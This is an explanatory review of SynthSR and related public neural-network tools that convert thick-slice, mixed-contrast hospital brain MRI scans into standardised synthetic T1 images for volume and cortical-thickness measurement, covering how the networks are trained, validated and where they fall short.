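# Public AI tools for turning heterogeneous clinical brain scans into standardised images: validation and limits

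## Why can standard software not measure most hospital brain scans?

Hospitals use magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to look for strokes, tumours, inflammation and shrinkage in the brain. Researchers also use it for morphometry, the measurement of the volume, thickness or shape of brain structures. Free software does this automatically, but it works reliably only on detailed scans that research projects collect and most hospitals do not. Several free tools now use neural networks to address this problem. One of them, SynthSR, comes with the measuring package FreeSurfer and converts an ordinary hospital scan into an artificial image of the kind the software needs. The reliability of measurements from such an image depends partly on what the hospital scan left out.

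### What the scanner records

An MRI scan is essentially a map of hydrogen, because nearly all of its signal comes from the hydrogen protons in water and fat (Gaeta, Galletta and colleagues, 2024, *T1 relaxation*). Inside the scanner's magnetic field, a radio pulse lifts these protons to a higher energy state and sets them turning in step. As they fall back, their magnetisation along the main field recovers, and T1 is the time it takes to reach 63% of its original value. Meanwhile, the protons drift out of step and the signal fades. T2 describes this fading, which is much quicker than the T1 recovery. Both times differ between tissues.

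The operator sets the time between pulses and when the scanner reads the signal. These settings determine which difference dominates the image. In a T1-weighted image, the cerebrospinal fluid (the watery liquid in and around the brain) is dark, white matter is bright, and grey matter lies in between. A T2-weighted image often shows the opposite order, as *Using magnetic resonance imaging to assess visual deficits* explains. FLAIR, the third common contrast, is usually a T2-type image with an extra pulse that cancels the signal from fluid. The fluid therefore appears dark, while diseased patches next to it, such as multiple sclerosis plaques, stay bright and easy to see.

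The same fluid can thus appear black, then white, then black in three images of one head taken minutes apart. The brightness values also have no fixed unit. FreeSurfer's *Morphometry Protocols* (2011) contrast the "arbitrary T1-weighting" of the usual research scan with true T1 values, which are measured in units of time and require at least two scans of another type. A program therefore cannot identify a tissue by looking up its brightness in a table.

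Each value in the image represents a small box of tissue called a voxel. In a typical research scan, each voxel is a cube with 1 mm sides, which makes the scan isotropic. Most hospital scans are anisotropic, with high resolution within each slice but low resolution from one slice to the next.

### What morphometry is for

Measurement starts with segmentation, which means labelling each voxel, or point of the scan, with the structure it belongs to. Calculating a structure's volume then takes little more than counting its voxels. Shrinkage of the hippocampus, which lies deep in the temporal lobe and is important for memory, is a well-established marker of Alzheimer's disease. In multiple sclerosis, researchers measure the loss of brain tissue, and FSL, another free package, includes a program that tracks this loss between repeated scans of one person. Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2025)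 note in *Machine learning-based reconstruction of 2D MRI for quantitative morphometry in epilepsy* that people with epilepsy often have subtle shrinkage of deep structures that may not look abnormal on a clinical scan, even at diagnosis.

Most of this work compares groups of patients with groups of healthy volunteers, so errors in individual measurements partly average out. Comparing a single patient with the general population, or with that patient's own earlier scan, is harder. Diagnosis from the image is a different task, because a radiologist looks for whatever is wrong and may not need volume measurements.

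*Odor Identification and Regional Gray Matter Atrophy* compared patients with Alzheimer's disease, patients with Parkinson's disease and healthy elderly people. It used T2-weighted, FLAIR and diffusion images in several orientations only for visual inspection, to rule out other diseases. The brain measurements came from a single T1-weighted scan with 1 mm slices.

### Why hospitals scan in thick slices

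According to *SynthSR* (Iglesias, Billot and colleagues, 2023), physicians typically prefer scans with 20 to 30 slices, a resolution below 1 mm within each slice, and a slice spacing (the distance between the centres of neighbouring slices) of 5 to 7 mm. Fewer slices take less time to read. The acquisition is also less sensitive to movement, which matters when a neurological illness makes it hard for the patient to lie still. By comparison, FreeSurfer recommends a 3D T1-weighted scan known as MPRAGE, which has 176 slices and takes about six minutes for a single contrast. A hospital examination usually includes several contrasts.

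Thick slices also have a physical advantage. Mulder, Keuken and colleagues (2019) point out in *Size and shape matter* that the signal stands out less from the noise as the voxel shrinks, so an operator who wants fine detail within the slice can compensate by making the slice thicker. A hospital voxel of 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 mm holds 1.25 cubic millimetres of tissue, hardly more than the research cube, so its shape does more harm than its size.

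Thin-slice 3D scanning is spreading. In *Quantification of the Impact of Slice Thickness on Volumetric Analysis*, Vogl, Ruff and colleagues (2026) call it state of the art around brain tumour surgery, but say it has not become routine outside the large centres, possibly because of time and cost. Changing the protocol also cannot improve scans that are already archived.

### What the software needs

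FreeSurfer's developers recommend 1 mm isotropic voxels and accept 1.3 × 1 × 1.3 mm. They recommend this resolution because FreeSurfer's standard procedure, recon-all, fits surfaces to the inside and outside of the cortex, the folded sheet of grey matter on the surface of the brain. The distance between the two surfaces is the cortical thickness. Juan Eugenio Iglesias (2025), in *Freesurfer Digest, Vol 257, Issue 14*, explained to a user that recon-all uses the T1 brightness values directly and works only with high-resolution, near-isotropic scans.

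The margin is narrow even then. On the same mailing list, Matt (2023), a user from the Human Connectome Project, put the thinnest areas of cortex at about 1.6 mm and advised at least two voxels across them, which would mean 0.8 mm voxels. In *The input for FreeSurfer*, Bruce Fischl (2020), a FreeSurfer developer, warned that 3 mm slices may be too thick. Too many voxels would then contain both banks of a sulcus, a groove between folds, making it hard to recover a surface from them.

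FSL's program for deep brain structures, *FIRST*, works differently but has a similar limit. It uses a statistical model, built from scans that experts labelled by hand, of how each structure varies in shape and how brightness changes across its border. The program aligns each new scan to a 1 mm template, then searches for the most probable shape given that brightness profile. In a T2-weighted scan, many of the profiles are reversed, going from light to dark instead of dark to light, so the manual allows only T1-weighted images.

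*Joint super-resolution and synthesis of 1 mm isotropic MP-RAGE volumes* (Iglesias, Billot and colleagues, 2021) reports that the tools in packages such as SPM, FreeSurfer and FSL mostly need near-isotropic scans and often lose accuracy quickly as voxels grow longer. According to the paper, certain Bayesian methods tolerate an unfamiliar contrast because they estimate the brightness of each tissue from the scan itself, but thick slices still degrade their results.

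The programs will often still run on a hospital scan and return a full table of volumes. The only warning that the numbers could be wrong may be a line in the documentation.

### One hippocampus, two scans

The hippocampus shows the problem because its long axis lies roughly parallel to the axial (horizontal) slices that hospitals often acquire. Iglesias and colleagues report that it is often visible in only two to four slices of a 5 mm axial scan. That is a height of very roughly 10 to 20 mm, so the same hippocampus would appear in about 10 to 20 slices of a 1 mm scan.

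At the top and bottom of the structure, a thick voxel contains hippocampus and something else. Its single value is then an average, and this blending is the partial volume effect. Suppose that on some T1-weighted scan fluid has a brightness of 20, grey matter 60 and white matter 100. A voxel 5 mm tall holds 2 mm of hippocampus, which is grey matter, with 3 mm of fluid above it. Its value is

(2 × 60 + 3 × 20) / 5 = 36.

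A program that sets the border at 40, halfway between the values of the two tissues, labels the whole voxel as fluid and misses 2 mm of hippocampus. If the hippocampus filled 3 mm of the voxel, the value would be 44, and the program would label the whole voxel as hippocampus, adding 2 mm. On a hippocampus 15 mm tall, either error changes the measured height by 13% at one edge alone. With 1 mm voxels, the same rule misplaces the edge by at most half a millimetre.

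A mixed voxel can also have the same value as a tissue it doesn't contain. In this example, a voxel that is half white matter and half fluid has a value of 60, the same as grey matter.

Such errors do not necessarily cancel out. Mulder and colleagues simulated an egg-shaped structure of 164.9 cubic millimetres, about the size of the small nuclei that surgeons target in deep brain stimulation, and had two experienced raters outline it at different resolutions. One rater's outline measured about 190 cubic millimetres with 0.5 mm cubic voxels, 222 with 1 mm cubic voxels, and 249 with voxels of 1 × 1 × 3 mm, which is 51% too large. The raters tended to include the structure's blurred rim. The hippocampus is many times larger, so the error is proportionally smaller.

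Vogl and colleagues found the same drift in patients. They measured the brain tumours of 46 people on slices of 1 mm, 3 mm and 4 to 5 mm, and the mean volume rose from 36.4 to 38.6 to 41.0 cubic centimetres. The thickest slices came from a different type of T1-weighted scan, which may account for part of the second increase. The 3 mm images were reconstructions, so slice thickness is the likelier cause of the first. The thickest slices overstated tumour volume by 16% on average, and by more for small tumours. Yet the correlation between the thinnest and thickest measurements was 0.995, because correlation shows whether the larger tumours still measure larger and does not detect a shift that affects them all. A patient scanned first with thin slices and later with thick ones could therefore appear to have a growing tumour when nothing had changed.

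Even when a scan is suitable, the software can measure it incorrectly. *Volume-based bias in automated measurements of lateral ventricle and hippocampal volumes* cites a study of older people, with and without Alzheimer's disease, in which 7.5% of FreeSurfer's hippocampus outlines were visibly wrong.

### Three ways to fill the gap between slices

The oldest remedy is interpolation, which computes new values between known ones by a fixed formula. For example, if a white matter voxel has a brightness of 100 and a fluid voxel 5 mm away in the next slice has a brightness of 20, linear interpolation adds the values 84, 68, 52 and 36 between them. The file now has 1 mm voxels, but the two middle values fall in the range of grey matter, so a program may label a 2 mm layer of tissue that was never measured. Ratcliffe and colleagues state that resampling creates the impression of an isotropic image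 and cannot undo the partial volume effect.

Like interpolation, super-resolution estimates a finer image from a coarser one, but it learns to do so from examples. Developers blur and downsample sharp scans to imitate thick slices, then train a neural network to recover the originals. The network learns regularities that no interpolation formula contains, such as the fact that the cortex is a continuous folded sheet.

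Contrast synthesis estimates how a scan would look in another MRI contrast, for example by turning a FLAIR scan into a T1-weighted one, without changing the resolution. A hospital FLAIR scan with 5 mm slices needs both super-resolution and contrast synthesis before FreeSurfer can use it, and SynthSR does both in one step.

No method can recover information that the scan never contained. The thick voxel with the value 36 was an average of five 1 mm layers, which gives one equation with five unknowns. Two layers of grey matter and three of fluid would produce that value whichever tissue was on top. Neighbouring voxels narrow the possibilities, and the network fills in the rest based on what was usual in the brains it was trained on. Contrast poses the same difficulty, since two tissues that differ on a T1-weighted scan may look alike on a FLAIR scan, where only their position and shape can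 distinguish them. The estimates tend to be good for ordinary anatomy but are least reliable for unusual anatomy, which is often the reason for the scan.

### Ten million scans a year

Hospital archives are attractive for research because they are so large. Iglesias and colleagues put the number of brain MRI examinations in the United States at about 10 million in 2019, most of them unsuitable for morphometry. They cite a *JAMA* article whose identifier dates from 2018, so the figure is better read as a rough yearly volume than as a count for 2019. It is still about a hundred times the size of one of the largest collections of research scans, a meta-analysis of some 100,000. Studies that link brain structure to genes or behaviour need thousands of participants, and hospital archives could supply them. The archives also include minorities whom research studies often miss, but they are not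 necessarily representative, because the people in them had a medical reason to be scanned.

Super-resolution and synthesis networks existed well before SynthSR, but Iglesias and colleagues name three obstacles that kept them from being used on these archives. One was that a network's performance fell quickly when it was given scans whose contrast or resolution differed from the data it was trained on. Almost every one of the 1,110 scanning sessions that the team downloaded from Massachusetts General Hospital had its own mix of contrasts, orientations and slice spacings.

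Networks also had to be retrained, or at least adapted, for each new combination of scans. The 2021 version of SynthSR trained on simulated images, so it needed no real examples of the hospital scan, but each trained network still worked only for the combination its user had specified in advance. Training the 2023 network took about two weeks on one graphics processor. Some methods avoid the need for matched examples by using the fine detail within a scan's slices to sharpen it across slices, but they also need retraining and cannot change the contrast.

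The last obstacle was disease. Iglesias and colleagues knew of no earlier method that could handle the range of tumours, strokes and other damage in a hospital archive. Measurement software also struggles with such damage, and stroke researchers have had to discard many patients whose scans failed quality checks, which shrinks the sample and may skew it. In multiple sclerosis, researchers commonly fill in lesions with the brightness of healthy white matter before measuring the brain. The 2023 version of SynthSR builds a similar step into its network, which, once trained, accepts scans of any contrast, orientation and slice spacing.

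## How does SynthSR turn any scan into a standard T1 image?

SynthSR's network takes a scan resampled to 1 mm voxels and calculates a T1-weighted image, the synthetic T1, on the same grid. It does this using its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts in small steps. At each step, the network processes an input whose correct output is known, and the training program changes the weights to reduce the error. Matched pairs of hospital and research scans of the same head are scarce, so the developers simulated the hospital scans and used real research scans as the correct outputs.

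### Twenty brains and their label maps

For the 2023 version, Iglesias and colleagues used 20 1 mm isotropic MPRAGE scans from the Open Access Series of Imaging Studies (OASIS), a public collection for research on ageing and Alzheimer's disease. Fourteen people were healthy and six had probable Alzheimer's disease. Their ages ranged from 18 to 82, with a mean of 51.3 and a standard deviation of 27.5. Ages spread evenly over that range would have a standard deviation of about 18, so most of the 20 must have been young or old rather than middle-aged.

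Each scan comes with a label map, a second 3D image in which every voxel stores a code for a structure instead of a brightness value. Members of the laboratory had outlined 36 brain regions by hand in earlier work, and an automatic program labelled the eyes, skull and soft tissue. The map needs these outer parts because hospital scans show them and the simulation can only generate labelled structures.

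### Simulating one hospital scan

A program called the generator makes a new simulated scan at every training step. Iglesias and colleagues described its stages in 2021, and the 2023 version keeps them but draws contrast and resolution from much wider ranges. The example below follows one simulated scan, with invented values in place of the generator's random ones.

The generator first picks one of the 20 brains at random and deforms its label map and MPRAGE scan in the same way. In the 2021 settings, it rotates the head by up to 10 degrees about each axis, stretches or shrinks it by up to 10% in each direction, and shears it slightly. It then adds an elastic warp by filling a coarse 10 × 10 × 10 grid with random arrows, interpolating smoothly between them and moving the tissue along the resulting flow. The flow is reversible almost everywhere, so it can enlarge a ventricle (one of the brain's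 fluid-filled chambers) or thin a stretch of cortex without tearing tissue or folding it over itself.

Next, the generator fills the deformed label map with intensities. It draws a random mean and standard deviation for each label, then samples each voxel's value from the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, that they define. Together, these distributions form a Gaussian mixture model. For example, on a scale from 0 to 255, fluid might get a mean of 40, white matter 90 and cortex 170, and one cortical voxel might get the value 163. The pattern need not match any real MRI contrast, and the next draw may make fluid the brightest tissue. The spread around each mean represents both natural variation within a tissue and scanner noise.

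Real scans also tend to be brighter in some parts of the head than in others, because the scanner's coils do not pick up signal evenly. The generator simulates this gradual variation, known as a bias field, by multiplying the image by a smooth random map. If the map has the value 1.1 at the cortical voxel, the voxel's intensity rises from 163 to about 179.

In the last stage, the generator imitates a scan's slices. It picks a slice orientation, spacing and thickness at random. Spacing and thickness often differ in hospital scans, because operators who space slices more than 5 mm apart usually keep them only 3 to 5 mm thick and leave gaps. For example, to imitate coronal slices (vertical, from ear to ear) that are 6 mm apart and 4 mm thick, the generator blurs the image from front to back to imitate the thickness, keeps one slice every 6 mm and interpolates back to 1 mm. In a block 192 mm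 long, 32 slices then hold simulated measurements and 160 hold interpolated values. Scanners differ in how strongly they excite tissue at each depth within a slice. These profiles are hard to model, so the generator uses a Gaussian blur and varies its width at random by up to 20%.

The network receives the simulated scan as input. Its target is the real MPRAGE scan of the same person, deformed in the same way and rescaled so that white matter has an average brightness of 1. The network has to preserve the deformation, since both images share it, and undo the changes the generator made only to the input, including the strange contrast, bias field, noise and thick slices.

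### From error to weight update

The network is a 3D U-net, the most widely used design for segmenting medical images. Its first half processes the image at five levels of decreasing resolution to capture context, such as where in the head a voxel lies. Its second half restores the full resolution and combines this context with fine detail from the first half. Every level applies filters of 3 × 3 × 3 voxels. The top level has 24 filters per layer, and the number doubles at each level below.

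From the simulated scan X, the U-net calculates a predicted T1 image, written f(X; θ), where θ stands for the weights. The training program then computes a single number, the loss, which measures how far the prediction is from the target:

L = L_reg + λ L_seg

The regression loss L_reg is the L1 error, which is the absolute difference in brightness between the predicted image and the target Y, summed over all voxels.

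L_reg = ‖Y − f(X; θ)‖₁

The segmentation loss L_seg tests whether a program can find the right structures in the predicted image.

L_seg = 1 − Dice[L_Y, SEG(f(X; θ))]

Here L_Y is the label map of the target, and SEG is a second U-net that the developers had already trained to label real MPRAGE scans from the same 20 people. The Dice overlap is twice the number of voxels that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their voxel counts. If the true and predicted outlines of a structure each contain 2,000 voxels and share 1,600, the Dice overlap is 0.8. Training uses a "soft" version, which is calculated from label probabilities and averaged over the structures.

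The weight λ sets how much the segmentation loss counts. Iglesias and colleagues chose 0.25 by visually inspecting results on a small held-out set of images. If L_reg were summed over several million voxels, it would far outweigh L_seg, which cannot exceed 1. The weighting makes sense only if L_reg is an average per voxel, as the following numbers assume.

Suppose one set of weights gives a fairly sharp image with an average error of 0.080 and a Dice overlap of 0.80. The loss is

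0.080 + 0.25 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.130.

Another set gives a blurrier image with a slightly smaller average error, 0.075, but a Dice overlap of only 0.70:

0.075 + 0.25 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.150.

On brightness alone, training would favour the blurry image. With the segmentation loss, it favours the sharp one.

The program then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. SEG's weights stay frozen because, if they changed too, training might produce odd images that only SEG could label correctly. The generator then discards the simulated scan and makes a new one. Over 250,000 steps, each of the 20 brains is used about 12,500 times, with a new shape and contrast each time.

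### What the segmentation loss adds

Blur arises because a thick-slice scan leaves the position of many borders uncertain. For example, a voxel might be white matter (brightness 1.0) in 60% of brains with similar surroundings and grey matter (0.7) in the other 40%. A squared-error loss is smallest at the mean, 0.88, which matches neither tissue. The L1 loss is smallest at the median, 1.0, so it gives crisper images, as Iglesias and colleagues also found in pilot tests. But the voxel then looks like definite white matter, and the image doesn't show the 40% chance that this is wrong.

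*Synthetic data in generalizable, learning-based neuroimaging* (Gopinath, Hoopes and colleagues, 2024), a review of the group's methods, reports that the images were blurrier than the developers wanted, even with the L1 loss. The problem is greatest for small structures with faint borders. The pallidum, a nucleus deep in the brain, is only slightly darker than the white matter beside it on a T1-weighted scan and fills well under 1% of the brain. An error at its edge hardly changes the average brightness error but can badly distort its measured volume. Averaging the Dice overlap over structures gives the pallidum far more influence than its size would.

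To test the segmentation loss, Iglesias and colleagues trained a second network without it. They ran both networks on 435 hospital scans from 41 patients, each of whom also had a real 1 mm T1-weighted scan that served as the reference. They then used FreeSurfer to measure volumes in all the images. The table shows the correlation between the volumes from the synthetic T1 and those from the reference scan.

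| Structure | With segmentation loss | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| White matter | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Cortical grey matter | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Subcortical grey matter | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Ventricles | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hippocampus | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Amygdala | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Thalamus | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Putamen | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Pallidum | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The pattern fits the explanation, since the large, sharply outlined ventricles gained nothing while the amygdala and pallidum gained most. The improvement was also measured with FreeSurfer, a different program from the frozen network used in training, so it reflects more than training to satisfy that network. The gains are modest, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them. The 435 scans came from only 41 people, so they are far from independent. Even with the segmentation loss, the pallidum still had the weakest correlation of the structures.

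Many image synthesis networks add a third, adversarial loss, which favours outputs that another network cannot distinguish from real scans. This makes images look highly realistic, but the added detail may not exist in the patient, so the developers left it out. L_reg and L_seg both compare the prediction with a known answer, which makes hallucination (anatomy in the output that the patient does not have) less likely. Hallucination is still possible, and Iglesias and colleagues state that SynthSR is not guaranteed to produce plausible images.

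### Why the contrasts are random

Training on simulations with deliberately extreme variety is called domain randomisation. Engineers first used it to train robot arms and to detect cars in street scenes. In SynthSR, the brightness of each tissue changes at every training step, so the network cannot rely on brightness to identify tissues. Training instead favours features that hold in any contrast, such as a structure's shape and its position relative to its neighbours. The simulated scans vary more than those any hospital produces, so a real scan falls within the range the network was trained on.

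The generator itself is not trained. *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (2025), a review of such methods, describes it as "weightless" and fully controllable, unlike generative networks that imitate existing images. Gopinath and colleagues point out that generative networks mostly interpolate between features of the scans they were trained on, and that a training set with little variety limits them.

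The best evidence for fully randomising the simulated scans, rather than matching them to the scans one actually has as the 2021 version did, comes from *SynthSeg* (Billot, Greve and colleagues, 2023). That study used nearly the same generator to train a network that labels a scan directly, without producing a synthetic T1. Versions retrained for each contrast and resolution on more realistic simulations scored on average 2.6 Dice points lower than the fully randomised network (a Dice point is 0.01), even on the type of scan each had been trained for. Narrowing the brightness range slightly made almost no difference, but narrowing it further lowered the score by 2.1 points. Leaving out the bias field lowered it by 3.7 points, and leaving out the deformations lowered it by 4.3.

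Iglesias and colleagues found the same tendency in SynthSR. Training with full randomisation led to slightly better separation of Alzheimer's patients from healthy people than training on simulations of the particular FLAIR scans in the test. They argue that every simulation gets some details wrong, such as the slice profile, and that a network trained on a narrow simulation comes to depend on those details.

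Where real training images are available, training on simulated scans works less well than training on real ones. In 2021, Iglesias and colleagues reduced research scans to a slice spacing of 5 mm and restored them in three ways. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical to the original, interpolation scored 0.69, a network trained on simulated scans 0.85, and a network trained on 500 real scans from the same research project 0.91. A hospital with hundreds of matched pairs from one scanner could probably train a better network for that scanner, but that network would be of little use for anything else.

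### How the network learns to erase lesions

SynthSR also learns inpainting, the replacement of a lesion with normal-looking tissue, from a difference between input and target. Iglesias and colleagues took lesion outlines from 60 people in three public collections, which cover Alzheimer's disease, brain tumours and stroke, and excluded these cases from their tests. During training, the generator places lesion outlines on the label maps at random and gives each lesion its own random brightness, as it does for other structures.

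The targets contain no lesions. Some of the 20 OASIS scans showed small areas of white matter damage, so the team used one program to find these areas and another to fill them with healthy-looking brightness values.

In the example, the generator might place the outline of a stroke in the white matter and sample a mean brightness of 210 for it. The input then has a bright patch where the target has normal white matter, with a brightness near 1, and any trace of the patch in the prediction raises the loss. At the next training step, the patch may be dark or nearly invisible. The network therefore cannot rely on brightness to recognise a lesion and has to use how it differs from normal anatomy.

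SynthSR is trained to preserve brain shrinkage. The random deformations change the size of structures in both the input and the target, and the real shrinkage of the six people with Alzheimer's disease also appears in both. A small hippocampus should therefore stay small in the output, even when the network removes a stroke next to it.

In training, a simulated stroke covers healthy tissue that is still present in the target image, so there is a correct answer to recover, unlike in a patient whose tissue is gone. The paper also describes no step that pushes neighbouring tissue aside, as a growing tumour does. Every simulated lesion needs a label with a definite edge, so the simulation cannot reproduce the gradual border of a tumour that infiltrates the brain. The developers acknowledge this as one of SynthSR's two main limitations.

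### Running the trained network

After training, the developers keep only the U-net that predicts the T1 image and discard the generator and the frozen segmentation network. The user runs the U-net with one command, giving the name of the hospital scan and a name for the output. There are no settings to tune, and the user does not need to remove the skull from the image or correct its bias field first.

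Suppose the scan has 24 axial slices spaced 6 mm apart, each with 512 × 512 voxels of 0.45 × 0.45 mm. It covers 230 × 230 × 144 mm, so the program interpolates it to 230 × 230 × 144 voxels of 1 mm. It then pads the image to 256 × 256 × 160 voxels, because the U-net's five levels require each side to be a multiple of 32. It also rescales the brightness so that the darkest voxel is 0 and the brightest is 1. A single pass through the network produces the synthetic T1. This takes less than 3 seconds on a graphics processor and about 15 to 20 seconds on an ordinary modern computer.

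The output always has 1 mm voxels and the general look of an MPRAGE scan, but sharper inputs with better contrast yield better images. In the 2021 experiments by Iglesias and colleagues, the border of the putamen, another deep nucleus, was much clearer when the network received four different scans of a patient than when it received only a FLAIR scan. Two synthetic T1s in the same format can therefore contain quite different amounts of information about the brain.

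Iglesias and colleagues advise on FreeSurfer's SynthSR page that when an examination yields several usable scans, users should process each one separately, measure every synthetic T1 and take the average or median of the measurements. They found that errors in aligning the scans cancelled out the benefit of feeding them to the network together.

### Versions and options

The name SynthSR covers several networks. Iglesias and colleagues used 39 research scans to build the 2021 networks, each of which handled only one combination of hospital scans. To set the simulated contrast, they ran an existing segmentation program on a few of the hospital scans, estimated the brightness of each tissue and widened the ranges fivefold. These networks could combine several scans of a patient, and they also received a "reliability map" that marked which voxels the scanner had measured and which were interpolated.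 The 2023 paper mentions no such map.

The developers released a general network before publishing a paper on it. Version 1.0 dates from July 2021 and became part of FreeSurfer with release 7.3.0. In the code's notes, Iglesias and colleagues told users that the 2021 paper had not covered the ability to handle any contrast, orientation and resolution, and asked them to cite *SynthSeg* for it. The paper on the general method, which gives no version number, appeared on 1 February 2023, and version 2.0 entered the development edition of FreeSurfer a week later. Users can still run the old network with the option --v1 if they need to repeat an earlier analysis. A study that reports only "SynthSR" does not identify which network it used.

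Images from portable ultra-low-field scanners required a separate network because they are noisy and have voxels of about 1.6 × 1.6 × 5 mm. Iglesias (2022) trained one that took a T1-weighted and a T2-weighted scan from such a machine together. The training used the same 20 OASIS scans and introduced the frozen segmentation network that the 2023 paper later tested. According to the 2022 paper, the training images included simulated damage such as stroke and haemorrhage. But according to the notes that accompany the code, its two-scan network was trained without any disease and will probably fail on strokes. The network that users downloaded may therefore have differed from the published one.

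Version 2.0 replaced the two-scan network with the --lowfield option, which needs only one scan. The older network required particular scan types and good alignment between them. The new one is trained much like the general network, but on simulated scans with lower resolution, more noise and stronger signal loss in parts of the image.

The tool also accepts computed tomography (CT) scans, which use X-rays. CT brightness is measured in Hounsfield units: air is −1,000, water is 0 and dense bone can exceed 1,000. Brain tissue lies between 0 and 80, which would take up less than 3% of the scale if the program rescaled a range of −1,000 to 2,000 to run from 0 to 1. The --ct option therefore limits values to the range 0 to 80 before rescaling. The documentation describes no special training for CT, so the network appears to treat the scan as another unfamiliar MRI contrast. The developers told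 FreeSurfer users that this works "to some extent".

### Is SynthSR immune to overfitting?

A network overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training images and so performs worse on new ones. Iglesias and colleagues describe SynthSR as "practically immune" to overfitting to image brightness, because the generator draws new brightness values at every step. They say the strong random deformations and randomly placed lesions prevent overfitting to shape.

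The claim about intensities is convincing for input contrast. The network cannot memorise brightness patterns that never recur, and the experiments with *SynthSeg* show that such training carries over to many types of real scan. The claim does not extend to the output, because every target has the brightness of the same 20 MPRAGE scans, and MPRAGE scans differ between projects. In 2021, the synthetic images differed from real ones partly because the two sets of MPRAGE scans had different contrast, for example in the brainstem.

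Randomising the parameters also produces only the kinds of variation that the generator models. The generator draws the value of each voxel independently, but modern scanners often collect less data than a full image requires and reconstruct the rest, which leaves noise that is correlated between voxels or stronger in some places. Gopinath and colleagues list this as a limitation and expect it to matter most when the signal is weak, as in low-field scans. Muhammad (2026), in *Flexible Multi-Stack Super-Resolution of Clinical Brain MRI Using Hetero-Orientation Variational Encoding*, notes that randomisation has concentrated on appearance and resolution and has neglected the geometry of hospital examinations, in which scans in different orientations may cover different parts of the head.

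Covering every combination of properties is difficult because each added property multiplies the number of combinations. With ten settings each, three properties give a thousand combinations and six give a million. Gopinath and colleagues call this the "curse of dimensionality".

The argument is weaker for anatomy than for contrast. However many contrasts the generator draws, its anatomy comes from smoothly deforming the same 20 real brains. The vectors that control the elastic warp are about 20 to 25 mm apart, so the warp can hardly reshape one cortical fold without moving its neighbours. It also cannot remove a structure that some people are born without, or create a cavity like those left by surgery.

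An ordinary check for overfitting would not reveal this. Developers usually track the error on a separate validation set during training, and a growing gap between that and the training error suggests overfitting. Iglesias and colleagues used no validation set in 2021 because simulated scans from the same generator would, on average, give the same error as the training scans. Their reasoning is correct, but it also means the training error cannot show how the network will perform on a brain unlike any in the training set.

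To test how much additional anatomy helps *SynthSeg*, Billot and colleagues trained networks on 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 hand-drawn label maps and tested them on six sets of scans. Training on a single brain gave Dice overlaps of 0.68 to 0.80. Accuracy stopped improving at five brains on all but one set, where it stopped at ten. Taken alone, this supports the idea that deformation makes up for a small number of brains.

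They then added 1,000 software-generated label maps from two other collections, half from young adults and half from older people, some with Alzheimer's disease. Overlap rose by about 2 Dice points in the test sets of older people, and by 4.7 points among the 30 people with the largest ventricles relative to head size. According to the paper, the added maps increased the variety of shapes "far beyond the capacity of the proposed spatial augmentation alone". So the plateau at five brains showed only that adding more brains of a similar kind helped little.

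The comparison probably overstates the effect of anatomy somewhat. The older people in the added maps came from the same research project as the 30 test cases, and FreeSurfer produced both the added maps and the reference outlines, so the network may also have learned FreeSurfer's labelling patterns. SynthSR's 20 brains, with ages up to 82 and six cases of Alzheimer's disease, may cover large ventricles better than the 20 hand-labelled brains in *SynthSeg* did. No published comparison shows how much SynthSR would gain from a thousand more brains.

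Adding them would be harder for SynthSR. In *SynthSeg*, the input and the target both come from the label map, so they match even if the map is inaccurate. SynthSR's input also comes from the label map, but its target is a real scan. If the automatic labels placed the edge of the hippocampus 1 mm too far out in every brain, the network would learn to move that edge inwards and would do so in patients' scans too. *SIAM* (2026), a paper on a newer segmentation method, reports that even networks trained entirely on label maps tolerate random errors at the borders but not systematic ones.

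*SIAM* nevertheless gives reason to think that a small training set can work. Its method uses only a few high-quality label maps, but it varies shape, including cortical thickness, as deliberately as brightness, and it copes well with cortical thicknesses that the original maps lack. This suggests that the range of shapes the generator can produce matters more than the number of brains it starts from. For SynthSR, it is least certain whether that range covers infants and severe disease. Its youngest training subject was 18, and Gopinath and colleagues warn that a network trained only on healthy adults may struggle with both.

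## Which other public tools exist, and is a synthetic image needed at all?

Most researchers who run SynthSR want to measure volume or cortical thickness, and the synthetic T1 is only a step towards that. Other networks trained on similar simulations calculate labels or cortical surfaces directly from the hospital scan. A few tools produce an image but keep the scan's original contrast.

### Where each route can go wrong

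SynthSR calculates a synthetic T1 from a hospital scan, and ordinary software such as FreeSurfer then segments it as if it were a real scan. Iglesias and colleagues processed 9,146 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital this way. Both steps can introduce errors. If SynthSR draws the edge of the hippocampus 1 mm too far out, FreeSurfer detects a crisp edge there, and nothing in the image marks it as an estimate. FreeSurfer then adds the errors it would make on any scan.

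Direct segmentation produces a label map and a table of volumes from the same hospital scan. Its main advantage is how it handles uncertain voxels. SynthSR tends to show a voxel that is probably white matter as definite white matter, while a segmentation network can output probabilities, such as 0.6 for white matter and 0.4 for grey. If 100 such voxels lie along a border, a program that measures the synthetic T1 may count 100 cubic millimetres of white matter. SynthSeg calculates volumes from the probabilities, so it would count 60 of white matter and 40 of grey. These volumes are right on average only if the probabilities are accurate, and the network still has to learn those probabilities from its training brains.

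The third route predicts the inner and outer surfaces of the cortex and returns its thickness. The main risk is a misplaced surface in the gaps between slices.

### SynthSeg and its robust version

SynthSeg resamples a scan of any contrast to 1 mm voxels and labels 32 regions. Billot and colleagues report that this takes about 6 seconds on a GPU and 2 minutes on a CPU. They warn that the network "sometimes falters" on scans that are noisy or have little contrast between tissues, and they offer a robust version for these cases.

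Gopinath and colleagues describe how the robust version works in stages. A first network labels only four tissue types. An autoencoder, a network that has learned to compress and rebuild realistic examples, makes this rough map more plausible. A final network then labels the individual regions, using the map as a guide. In *Robust machine learning segmentation for large-scale analysis* (2023), Billot, Magdamo and colleagues reduced research scans of four contrasts to slice spacings of 3, 5 and 7 mm. Both versions stayed above 80 Dice points. The original was up to 1.4 points better at 1 mm, and the robust version was up to 1.6 points better at lower resolutions. The thick slices were simulated, so they lacked some imperfections of real ones.

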